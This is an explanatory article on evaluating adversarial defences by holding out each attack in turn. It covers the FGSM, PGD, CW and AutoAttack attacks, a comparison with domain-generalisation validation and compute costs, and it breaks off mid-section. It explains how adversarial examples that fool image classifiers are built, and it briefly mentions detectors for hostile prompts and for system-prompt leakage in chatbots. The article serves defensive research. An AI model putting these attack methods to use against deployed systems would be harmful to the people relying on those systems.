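# Why leave-one-attack-out cross-validation is rarely used to evaluate adversarial defences, and what it costs

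## Attacks, defences and the idea of holding one attack out

Leave-one-attack-out cross-validation estimates how well a defence for a machine-learning model will work against attacks absent from its training. The designers train the defence on all the attacks they know except one, test it on that one, and repeat the process until they have tested it on each attack. Researchers use the procedure mainly for detectors, which are separate programs that flag hostile inputs. Those who train the model itself to withstand attacks mostly avoid it because retraining the model for each attack takes too much computation.

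### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the best-known one from a photograph of a panda. They moved every colour value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

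The damage comes more from the direction of the changes than from their size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why by considering one unit of a network that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If each value shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The sum therefore changes more in larger images, even though each value still shifts by only $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum moves by about 1,054 times the average weight. With random noise, the shifts mostly cancel.

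Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, meaning the stated limits on what an attacker knows and may change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the limit on changes as a set: starting from an image $x$, the attacker may submit any valid image $z$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. A common distance is the largest change to any single value,

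$$\|z - x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i - x_i| .$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the $L_\infty$ limit as a budget per pixel, where any number of pixels may change by up to that limit. The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker does not, and often builds adversarial examples against a substitute model in the hope that they will also fool the real one.

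### The attacks that recur

An attack is a procedure that produces adversarial examples. Most of the attacks below search the allowed set for an input that maximises the model's loss $L$, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. In the formulas, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the rule behind the gibbon:

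$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Taking the sign keeps only that direction, so each pixel moves by $\epsilon$. FGSM needs very little computation because the gradient takes a single backward pass through the network.

Kurakin and colleagues turned the single step into many. Their basic iterative method, BIM, applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step and, after each step, clips any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. PGD, projected gradient descent, has the same core:

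$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back to the nearest point in the allowed set. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as an iterated, clipped FGSM that starts from a random point near the image. Since BIM clips too, PGD and BIM differ in little besides the starting point, which matters once someone trains on one and tests on the other.

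*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the momentum iterative method (MIM, also written MI-FGSM). At each step, MIM adds the current gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones and follows the sign of the total. With a decay factor of zero, it reduces to iterated FGSM. Momentum helps most when the attacker has to build the images on a substitute model. Dong and colleagues built images against one Inception network, and 48.8% of them fooled a different Inception network, compared with 22.8% without momentum.

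CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, optimises something else. Instead of maximising the usual loss within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that succeeds, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta).$$

Here $f$ compares the network's raw score for the label the attacker wants with its highest score for any other label, and $f$ falls to zero or below once the attacker's label scores highest. The constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. Carlini and Wagner used the attack against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image, so the 0.5% figure, though accurate for the attacks then known, was a very poor guide to how the defence would perform against the next one.

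AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a standard ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured a lower robust accuracy (the share of correct answers on adversarial examples) than the original papers had reported. They proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack is a fixed set of procedures, whereas an adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence with knowledge of how it works, and is often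 a harder test.

Several of these attacks work in much the same way. Attacks that do, such as those that follow the sign of the gradient, form an attack family. *MetaAdvDet* (2019), a paper on detecting new attacks, groups MIM and FGSM together for this reason and never uses the same group in both the training set and the test set.

### Training the model, or guarding it

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

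$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner loop attacks: for each training image it runs a procedure such as PGD to find a change that makes the loss large. The outer loop learns: it adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the images that the inner loop has just produced. Then the inner loop has to start again, because the parameters have moved and the old adversarial examples no longer target the current model.

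Adversarial training helps against the attack used in training. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model with FGSM, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. It is less clear how far the gain extends to other attacks, and the case for holding attacks out depends on this. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. If this were fully true, a defender facing these attacks could train on PGD and would learn little from holding others out.

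The conjecture has fared better than most claims in this field. In 2020, Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated. But they also found that PGD overestimated robustness, which they attributed to its fixed step size and its loss. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a network on PGD and tracked its accuracy against PGD and CW under the same distance measure. Accuracy against one attack could rise while accuracy against the other fell. One reason they offer is that the two attacks optimise different losses.

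A detector is a different kind of defence, a separate classifier that flags hostile inputs and leaves the protected model unchanged. The model's clean accuracy, its share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, therefore stays the same, though the detector may wrongly flag some of those inputs. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) trained detectors for ordinary image networks on samples from one quick attack and tested them on samples from the others. Because the protected network does not change, the same adversarial examples can be used to train many detectors, whereas adversarial training changes the network and so cannot rely on a fixed set.

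### From random folds to attack folds

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data. The experimenter divides the data at random into $k$ equal parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Each round is called a fold, and the estimate is the average of the $k$ scores.

Random folds give no information about unseen attacks, which are attacks that the experimenter kept out of training altogether. If an experimenter divides 3,000 adversarial images, 1,000 each from FGSM, PGD and CW, at random into five equal folds, every training set holds 2,400 images, with about 800 from each attack. The test images are new, but all three attacks are known, meaning that they also produced images in the training set.

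The remedy is to divide the data by attack. *EVAX* (2026), which describes a detector of attacks on computer processors, keeps the name k-fold but removes every sample of one attack in each fold, so that none of them can influence either training or the choice of model. With FGSM, PGD and CW the procedure runs like this:

1. Set FGSM aside. Train the defence from scratch on PGD and CW, then measure its accuracy on FGSM examples.
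2. Discard that model. Train a new one on FGSM and CW, and measure its accuracy on PGD examples.
3. Discard that one too. Train on FGSM and PGD, and measure accuracy on CW examples.
4. Average the three accuracies, and report each of them as well.

For $K$ attacks $A_1, \dots, A_K$, write $\theta_{-k}$ for the model trained without $A_k$ and $R(\theta_{-k}, A_k)$ for its robust accuracy on $A_k$. The score is

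$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\theta_{-k}, A_k).$$

The individual scores matter as well as the average, because an average of 60% may come from three scores near 60%, or from two near 90% and one near zero. In the second case, an attacker free to choose would use the attack with the score near zero. The average evaluates the training method rather than a model that a defender would deploy, since each of the $K$ models is trained without one of the known attacks. The final model would normally be trained on all $K$.

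When attacks are closely related, the experimenter can hold out a whole family at a time, which is called leave-one-family-out. The term "cross-validation" alone is not enough to identify the design. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses it for the reverse design, in which a detector is trained on one attack and tested on the other seven.

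Scores on held-out attacks can be used to report how good a defence is or to choose between versions of it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which studies attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, uses them only for reporting. In each fold, one attack family is left out of the training and validation data and appears only in the final test. Choosing between versions is model selection, which means using a validation score to pick a stopping point or hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust by itself). Goodfellow and colleagues did this when they ended training once the error on adversarial validation images stopped improving, but those images came from a known attack. Selecting by scores on held-out attacks would instead favour the version that generalises best to new attacks.

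If an experimenter tries twenty settings and reports the best held-out result, part of that result is luck, and the held-out attack has in effect helped to tune the defence. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) gives a rival method a small advantage of this kind. The paper proposes a detector for hostile prompts to language models and, in each fold, tunes the detector's alarm threshold without the held-out attack family. For the rival, however, it reports whichever of five window lengths scored best on that family. With the proposed detector at its standard setting, the rival's F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, is equal or 0.01 to 0.02 higher. The choice of window could easily account for a lead that small.

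The clean solution is to hold out a second attack inside each fold. If CW is reserved for the final test, the experimenter would compare settings by training on FGSM and validating on PGD, then the other way round, and then retrain on both and test on CW. This multiplies the training runs, and even the plain procedure requires more than many researchers will accept.

*Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is unusually explicit about why its main experiments do not hold out each attack in turn. The defence trains an image classifier on adversarial examples with the aim of resisting unseen attacks, so the procedure would suit it. The paper notes that researchers in domain generalisation, who train on data from several sources so that a model works on a new one, usually hold out one source at a time, which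 is feasible because public datasets contain very few sources. It says attacks are too numerous for this, because leaving each one out in turn would take too much training time, and generating adversarial samples for every attack is also slow. The main experiments therefore use a fixed attacker pool, a set of known attacks chosen once for all training, and keep the remaining attacks for the test.

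## Leave-one-domain-out validation, and how far an attack resembles a domain

Researchers in domain generalisation have long held out whole sources of data, which they call domains, so their results are a good guide to what the procedure can do for attacks. A standard example is PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in four styles, each treated as a domain: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The pictures fall into seven classes (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people). A researcher trains a classifier on three styles and tests whether it recognises the same classes in the fourth.

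The researcher also has to choose hyperparameters without looking at the fourth style. In ordinary supervised learning this is easy, because the validation images come from the same source as the test images. Here the researcher has no validation images in the fourth style, and has to decide which of the available scores best predicts accuracy on it.

### Three ways to choose a model

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compares three methods for choosing hyperparameters and argues that a domain-generalisation algorithm is incomplete unless its designers specify one. Some earlier researchers never explained how they chose their hyperparameters and may have used the test data.

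In training-domain validation, the researcher sets aside part of every training domain. If sketches are the test domain, the researcher could train on 80% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and keep the hyperparameter setting that scores best on the other 20%. This makes sense if the test images resemble the training images.

In leave-one-domain-out validation, the researcher trains three models for each setting, each without one of the three training domains, and tests each model on the domain it has not seen. If $A_e(h)$ is the accuracy on domain $e$ of a model trained with setting $h$ on the other training domains, and there are $m$ training domains, the chosen setting is

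$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{m} \sum_{e=1}^{m} A_e(h).$$

The researcher then retrains with $\hat{h}$ on all $m$ domains. This procedure assumes that training and test domains come from one larger population, and that the goal is good average accuracy over it.

The third method, test-domain validation, uses images from the test domain, so it is also called the oracle. Nobody can do this for a truly unknown domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark. It does give a rough idea of how much selection could improve. They evaluated each hyperparameter setting on the test domain only once, at the end of training, so the oracle's score can be too low as well as too high.

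### What the comparison found

The comparison covered fourteen algorithms on seven image datasets. For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total. (Their 2020 preprint covered nine algorithms and 45,900 models, and the three selection methods ranked in the same order.) They released the code as a testbed called DomainBed, which much of the field now uses.

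The simplest algorithm, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average error. The table gives ERM's test accuracy in per cent under each selection method, for all seven datasets together and for three of them. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations, and Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits in two colours.

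| Selection method | Average of seven | Colored MNIST | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 51.5 | 85.5 | 46.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 36.7 | 83.0 | 41.4 |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 68.7 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 53.0 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worst, and all fourteen algorithms averaged 2.1 to 5.0 points lower with it than with training-domain validation. The selection method mattered more than the algorithm, since the best of the other thirteen algorithms beat ERM by only 0.9 points with training-domain validation.

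However, about three fifths of ERM's 3.4-point loss comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets the average loss is 1.5 points. Colored MNIST is an artificial case in which the model has to classify digits as below five or not, and ERM's 36.7% is worse than guessing. This is probably because colour predicts the answer in one direction in two of the three domains and in the opposite direction in the third. If the test domain is one of the two that agree, the two training domains have opposite colour rules. A model trained on either one alone will learn its rule and get most answers wrong on the other, so the setting with the best held-out score is one with which the model learns very little.

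So the evidence generally counts against leave-one-domain-out validation, but its disadvantage is fairly small on datasets of real images. On Terra Incognita, several algorithms did better with it than with training-domain validation.

### Two rotations under one name

Accounts of the field disagree on how common leave-one-domain-out validation is. In their survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) call it the most prevalent of the three strategies. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in its area use training-domain validation, and mainly uses it too.

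The most likely reason is that researchers use the same name for two procedures. One is an outer rotation of the test domain. On PACS, researchers test on sketches, then cartoons, then paintings, then photographs, and report the four accuracies and their average. The other is the selection method above, an inner rotation that also holds out each remaining domain in turn to choose hyperparameters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) describe the outer rotation in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* when they write that existing methods usually follow the "leave-one-domain-out protocol". *DGSAM* (2025), which proposes a training algorithm, uses the term "leave-one-out cross-validation" for a design that rotates the test domain but selects the model on validation images from the training domains. The outer rotation is therefore routine and much more common than the inner one.

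The two require very different amounts of training. On PACS, with the hyperparameters already fixed, the outer rotation takes 4 trainings, one for each test domain. Comparing 20 settings by training-domain validation takes one training per setting for each test domain, or 80 in all. Leave-one-domain-out validation also holds out each of the three remaining domains in turn, so each setting needs 4 × 3 = 12 trainings, and 20 settings need 240. Retraining the selected setting for each test domain adds 4 more.

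Half of these 240 trainings are duplicates if the researcher tries the same settings for every test domain. A model trained only on photographs and cartoons can be validated on paintings when sketches are the test domain, and on sketches when paintings are the test domain. Facebook's *model_selection.py*, the part of the DomainBed code that applies the three selection methods, reuses such runs. Four domains form only six pairs, so each setting needs 6 inner trainings instead of 12, and 20 settings need 120 instead of 240.

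The outer rotation takes little computation because there are few domains, between three and six in each DomainBed dataset, and the data are the same in every fold. The images therefore need preparing only once, and some of the computation can be done once too. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, froze the early layers of an image network, ran every picture through them once, and stored the results. Each training then only had to adjust the last part of the network, in 200 short steps. With savings like these, Zaveri could run 64,000 trainings in a preliminary study alone.

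*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization (2024)* warns that, even when each domain is held out in turn for testing, information from the test domain can still influence the hyperparameter search under DomainBed's rules. It recommends testing each trained model on several domains instead of the usual one.

### Why held-out validation scores are unstable

Zaveri tested in November 2026 whether validating on held-out domains leads to better hyperparameters. The preliminary study, on PACS and a set of product reviews, scored each candidate by averaging its mean accuracy over the held-out domains with its lowest accuracy on any of them. With the better of two search methods, choosing by this score instead of by training-domain validation lowered test accuracy by 0.12 points on PACS, which is well within the noise, and by 0.34 points on the reviews, where the loss appeared in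 nine of ten repetitions. Held-out scoring also took three times as many training runs per candidate.

The main study designed its selection rule more carefully. Zaveri developed one rule using 64 hyperparameter settings and two image datasets, looking freely at the datasets' test results. The rule keeps the 16 settings that do best in training-domain validation, then picks the one with the best held-out score, now defined as the average over held-out domains minus the standard deviation between them. Zaveri then fixed the rule and applied it to two new datasets with 14 test domains in total. It scored 0.097 points higher on average than plain training-domain validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, and did better on five test domains and worse on nine.

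On all 14 test domains, the setting chosen by held-out validation had a better held-out score than the one chosen by training-domain validation. In nine cases it had worse test accuracy. The interval includes a gain of nearly a point, and Zaveri used one network and very short training, so the study does not show that held-out validation is useless. But it gives no reason to do the extra training runs.

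A simpler version, the plain held-out average of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, looks worse still. On the eight test domains for which Zaveri measured all 64 settings, the setting chosen by training-domain validation fell an average of 0.94 points short of the best available, while the one chosen by the plain held-out average fell 2.06 points short. How well the held-out average ranked the settings depended on the dataset. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, its ranking matched the true ranking slightly better than that of training-domain validation (a rank correlation of 0.980 against 0.941). On VLCS, the other dataset, it was clearly worse (0.668 against 0.806). A researcher facing a new domain cannot know which case applies.

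There are at least three reasons for the instability. The first is that domains differ widely in difficulty. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM on PACS, it reached 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches. The result of validating on a single held-out domain therefore depends heavily on which domain is chosen, and Khoee and colleagues warn that results may lack stability for this reason. Rotating through all the domains removes that arbitrary choice, but the result is still an average of three or four very different numbers.

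Accuracy also depends on the random seed, which affects the starting weights and the order of the images. Zaveri retrained the same settings with different seeds. On Terra Incognita, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was typically 2.25 points, far more than the average difference between the selection rules. On 11 of the 14 test domains, whether the new rule beat training-domain validation depended on the seed. A researcher who trains once per fold could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better setting.

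The remaining reason is that the inner models train on fewer domains. On PACS the final model trains on three domains, but the models used to choose its hyperparameters train on only two, and a setting that suits two domains may not suit three. Zaveri could not separate this effect from the others. If it were the main cause, the new rule should have done better on SVIRO, which has ten domains, so the inner models train on eight and the final one on nine. Instead it lost 0.25 points there and gained 0.44 on Terra Incognita, which has only four domains. The results are so noisy that this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the missing domain is not the only cause.

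The last problem can be more serious for attacks. In the earlier example, where CW is reserved for the final test, each inner model trains on only one attack, while the final model trains on two.

None of this counts against the outer rotation, which is used only to measure how a method does on each unseen domain, not to make choices. Zhang, Zhang and Liu criticise it on other grounds. They tested eighteen methods on images of Chinese characters and on DomainNet, a large dataset with six domains, while varying which domains the models trained on and how many. They argue from the results that the usual rotation is unreliable on its own, and recommend also reporting how accuracy changes when a researcher adds a training domain or swaps one for another. Designers of defences could do the same with the attacks in their attacker pool.

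### Can a classifier tell attacks apart?

Treating an attack as a domain makes sense only if different attacks produce recognisably different data. Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained a defence on this analogy, checked whether they do. They took aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and used them to attack one image classifier, already adversarially trained on PGD, in nine ways. These included CW, AutoAttack, PGD under three distance measures, and DeepFool, which moves an image in small steps towards the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. They ran some attacks at two strengths.

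They then subtracted each original picture from its adversarial version, leaving only the change, and trained a second classifier to name the attack that made it. This classifier was a large pretrained image model in which they adjusted only the last layer. It named the right attack 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine attacks.

The classifier made two systematic mistakes. The first was to label the stronger version of DeepFool as PGD. Both attacks could change any colour value by at most 8/255, and they did almost equal damage. The attacked model kept an accuracy of 46.3% against one and 47.3% against the other. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a new classifier on these two attacks alone, it gave the correct attack an average probability of 63%, compared with 50% for chance. The two attacks are therefore distinguishable, but they overlap a good deal.

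The classifier's other mistake was to take the weaker version of CW for the stronger one or for AutoAttack. This happened because the software stops the CW search when it makes no progress and sometimes returns an image that has hardly changed, which leaves little trace of the attack to recognise. When the classifier had only five attacks to choose from, each at a single strength, its accuracy rose to 66.3%, compared with 20% by chance.

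The experiment partly supports the analogy. Attacks leave different traces, even when they share a distance measure and a limit. But with nine attacks, the classifier was wrong more than half the time, even though removing the picture had made the traces as easy to see as possible. The result also comes from pictures of aeroplanes and one attacked model, and could be different elsewhere. Most importantly, two attacks can leave different traces and still be equally easy or equally hard for a defence, which can only be learned by training a defence on one and testing it on the other.

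The list of nine also shows that the number of "domains" depends on how a researcher counts attacks. PACS has had four set styles since it was published. But a researcher can count PGD as one attack, as three (one for each distance measure), or as more by also separating different limits and numbers of steps. This choice determines how many folds there are and how new the held-out attack is.

### Where the resemblance ends

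In one respect, attacks are easier to hold out than domains. Leaving sketches out of PACS removes 3,929 pictures, well over a third of the dataset. An experimenter who leaves out CW can still apply PGD to every training image, so the training set becomes less varied but no smaller.

The same fact creates a risk that test data will leak into training. If a picture of an aeroplane appears in training with a PGD perturbation and in the test set with a CW perturbation, the model has already been trained on that aeroplane. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz met this problem with Rotated MNIST, a dataset whose domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. Earlier researchers had used the same digits at every angle, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided the digits among the angles instead. An experimenter who holds out an attack also has to hold out some of the underlying images.

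Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that known and unknown domains come from the same population, which is hard to check even for pictures. The assumption is harder to justify for attacks because people invent them, unlike drawing styles, to defeat particular systems, and there is no limit to how many they can invent. Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply the procedure to attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) holds out whole datasets, and whole categories of attack, to test classifiers that flag hostile prompts, though such scores only measure performance on attacks that somebody has already thought of.

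Nor does an attacker pick an attack at random. In domain generalisation the average over held-out domains is a reasonable summary, since a user who will meet all four styles of picture gets roughly the average accuracy. An attacker can try several attacks on the same image and keep whichever works. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore count an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack in a set $\mathcal{D}$:

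$$\mathcal{R} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \ell_{01}(\theta, D(x), y)\Big],$$

where $D(x)$ is the image after attack $D$, and $\ell_{01}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The difference can be large. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40% of images. The average accuracy is 60%. If they fool it on the same images, $\mathcal{R}$ is also 60%, but if they fool it on entirely different images, $\mathcal{R}$ is only 20%. It can therefore be lower than the accuracy against the worst single attack, and nobody can work it out from the separate scores of a leave-one-attack-out table.

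Finally, adversarial training has to keep regenerating its examples as the model changes, whereas the pictures in a domain stay the same throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most methods for domain generalisation assume fixed domains. They note that shifting data are known to cause poor generalisation in other areas, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so a method that works well across styles of picture may not work across attacks. The changing examples also rule out the shortcut that made Zaveri's 64,000 trainings possible, which was to run a fixed set of pictures through the frozen layers only once.

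## What it costs to hold out each attack in turn

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into making the adversarial examples, so the computation needed to hold out each attack in turn depends on how much each attack requires. This can be measured in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the network's output for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per image in every epoch, which is one run through the training set.

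### What one attack costs

FGSM computes one gradient, so it adds one forward and one backward pass per image. PGD, BIM and MIM add one of each per step, so ten steps take ten times as much computation as FGSM. The model must also train on the finished examples, so an epoch of adversarial training with $T$-step PGD should take about $T + 1$ times as long as an ordinary epoch.

CW takes much more computation because it solves its minimisation problem for several values of the constant $c$. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports that most implementations take 10,000 steps by default. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so one image takes 20,000 passes, a thousand times as many as with ten-step PGD.

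To compare attacks fairly, Cinà and colleagues limited each one to 2,000 passes per image and timed them all on the same type of graphics card. Every attack searched for the smallest change that fools the model, so FGSM, for example, ran about 20 times per image with different limits. The counts are therefore higher than in normal use, and the times are useful only for comparing attacks. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10 under the $L_\infty$ limit. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

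| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Running time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40 | 20 | 7.9 |
| DeepFool | 129 | 128 | 64.1 |
| PGD | 1,000 | 990 | 281.8 |
| BIM | 999 | 989 | 692.3 |
| APGD | 775 | 755 | 711.5 |
| CW | 1,321 | 640 | 2,314.4 |

PGD made 33 times as many passes as FGSM and took 36 times as long, but for other attacks the pass count predicts the time poorly. BIM made the same number of passes as PGD but took two and a half times as long, probably because its code came from a different software library. CW took eight times as long as PGD with slightly fewer passes.

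The number of steps is an even worse guide to an attack's running time than the number of passes. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings internally, which multiplies the work without changing the nominal number of steps. One library's version of APGD restarts five times by default, while the original starts once. Timing the actual code is therefore a better way to estimate how long a cross-validation will take.

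AutoAttack takes even more computation. It runs its four attacks in sequence, and each attack after the first works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021, *RobustBench*). *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the average number of passes per image on a well-defended CIFAR-10 model, both for the whole ensemble and for each attack.

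| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | 378 | 378 | 70.36 |
| APGD with a second loss | 649 | 642 | 67.78 |
| FAB | 1,299 | 639 | 68.26 |
| Square Attack | 3,873 | 0 | 74.05 |
| AutoAttack | 5,344 | 1,322 | 67.73 |

The attacks took more computation in total when run separately than when run together, presumably because each one, when run alone, had to attack images on which another would already have succeeded. Square Attack makes most of the forward passes because it works without gradients and searches by trial and error.

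AutoAttack takes more compute on better defences because it stops testing an image as soon as an attack succeeds. Across the CIFAR models that Pan and colleagues list, it makes roughly 7,300 to 8,000 forward passes for each image on which every attack fails. Testing the top two CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one Nvidia V100 card.

### Fresh examples and stored ones

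Adversarial training has to make fresh examples for every batch of images, because each update changes the model. A model trained on a stored set could learn to classify those images correctly and still be vulnerable to new ones. Over 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD computes 100 million gradients, whereas generating a stored set once would take 500,000. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes adversarial training as often limited by the cost of graphics processors.

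Stored examples are enough for training detectors. They are also enough when the threat model gives the attacker access only to a substitute network, because the attacker's images then do not depend on the defended model's weights.

Experimenters sometimes use stored examples for testing too, which takes less computation but makes the test easier for the defence. Zhang and colleagues describe generating their test attacks with the undefended network that guides their training, and then keeping them fixed. Such a test measures whether examples made for one network also fool another. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that these attacks were much easier to withstand than a direct attack. The defended model classified 69.9% of images correctly under one form of PGD but only 64.5% of unaltered images, so an attacker who knew the model could have caused more errors by leaving the images unaltered.

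In a cross-validation, the experimenter would therefore have to attack each fold's model separately, because each fold produces different weights.

### The cost of all the folds

Suppose there are $K$ known attacks and each model trains for $E$ epochs. Let $b$ be the base cost of an epoch without any attacks, and let $g_k$ be what attack $k$ adds to it. Nearly all of $g_k$ is the cost of generating examples, and the rest is the cost of training on them. One training on all the attacks costs

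$$C_{\text{pool}} = E\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big).$$

The fold that holds out attack $k$ saves $g_k$ in every epoch. Over the whole cross-validation, each attack is missing from one fold and present in the other $K - 1$, while every fold pays the base cost. The total is

$$C_{\text{folds}} = E\Big(Kb + (K-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big).$$

Writing $G$ for the sum of the $g_k$ and dividing the second cost by the first gives

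$$\frac{C_{\text{folds}}}{C_{\text{pool}}} = K - \frac{G}{b + G}.$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so training all the folds takes between $K - 1$ and $K$ times as much compute as training once on all $K$ attacks. The attacks usually account for most of the compute, in which case the ratio is close to $K - 1$. A defender who also wants a final model trained on all $K$ attacks must train once more, which brings the ratio close to $K$.

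A single training run also takes more compute as $K$ grows. If every attack takes the same amount of compute $g$, the folds take $E\big(Kb + K(K-1)g\big)$ in total. This grows roughly with the square of $K$, so doubling the number of attacks means about four times as much compute for the cross-validation.

Testing adds a cost $t_k$ for running the held-out attack against each fold's model. With $S$ random seeds and $H$ hyperparameter settings, the whole bill is

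$$S H \Big[ E\big(Kb + (K-1)G\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \Big].$$

Seeds and settings also multiply the compute needed for a fixed pool, so they hardly affect the ratio between the two designs. But they do affect whether the larger design is feasible. Tripling the compute is tolerable when the single training run takes a day, but impractical when the hyperparameter search already takes four months.

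The test term is small for a simple attack. Running ten-step PGD on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes about a thousandth of the gradients needed to train on PGD for 200 epochs. The term is much larger for AutoAttack. At the pass counts in the table above, one evaluation takes about 67 million passes, compared with 220 million for 200 epochs of training with ten-step PGD.

Testing each model against many attacks at many strengths multiplies the term again. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that combines nine attacks with 20 strengths, or 180 attack runs per model. Twelve folds would require 2,160 runs.

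### A worked example from measured times

Zhang and colleagues, who rejected the protocol because it takes too much computation, published enough timings to check their judgement. An epoch of ordinary training took 18 seconds for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, using four Nvidia GTX 2080 Ti cards. Adversarial training with PGD took 590 seconds, about 33 times as long, as one would expect from PGD with some 32 steps. Their own method, which trains a network to imitate an undefended one even when its input is adversarial, took 1,350 seconds with PGD alone and 2,530 seconds with PGD and MIM.

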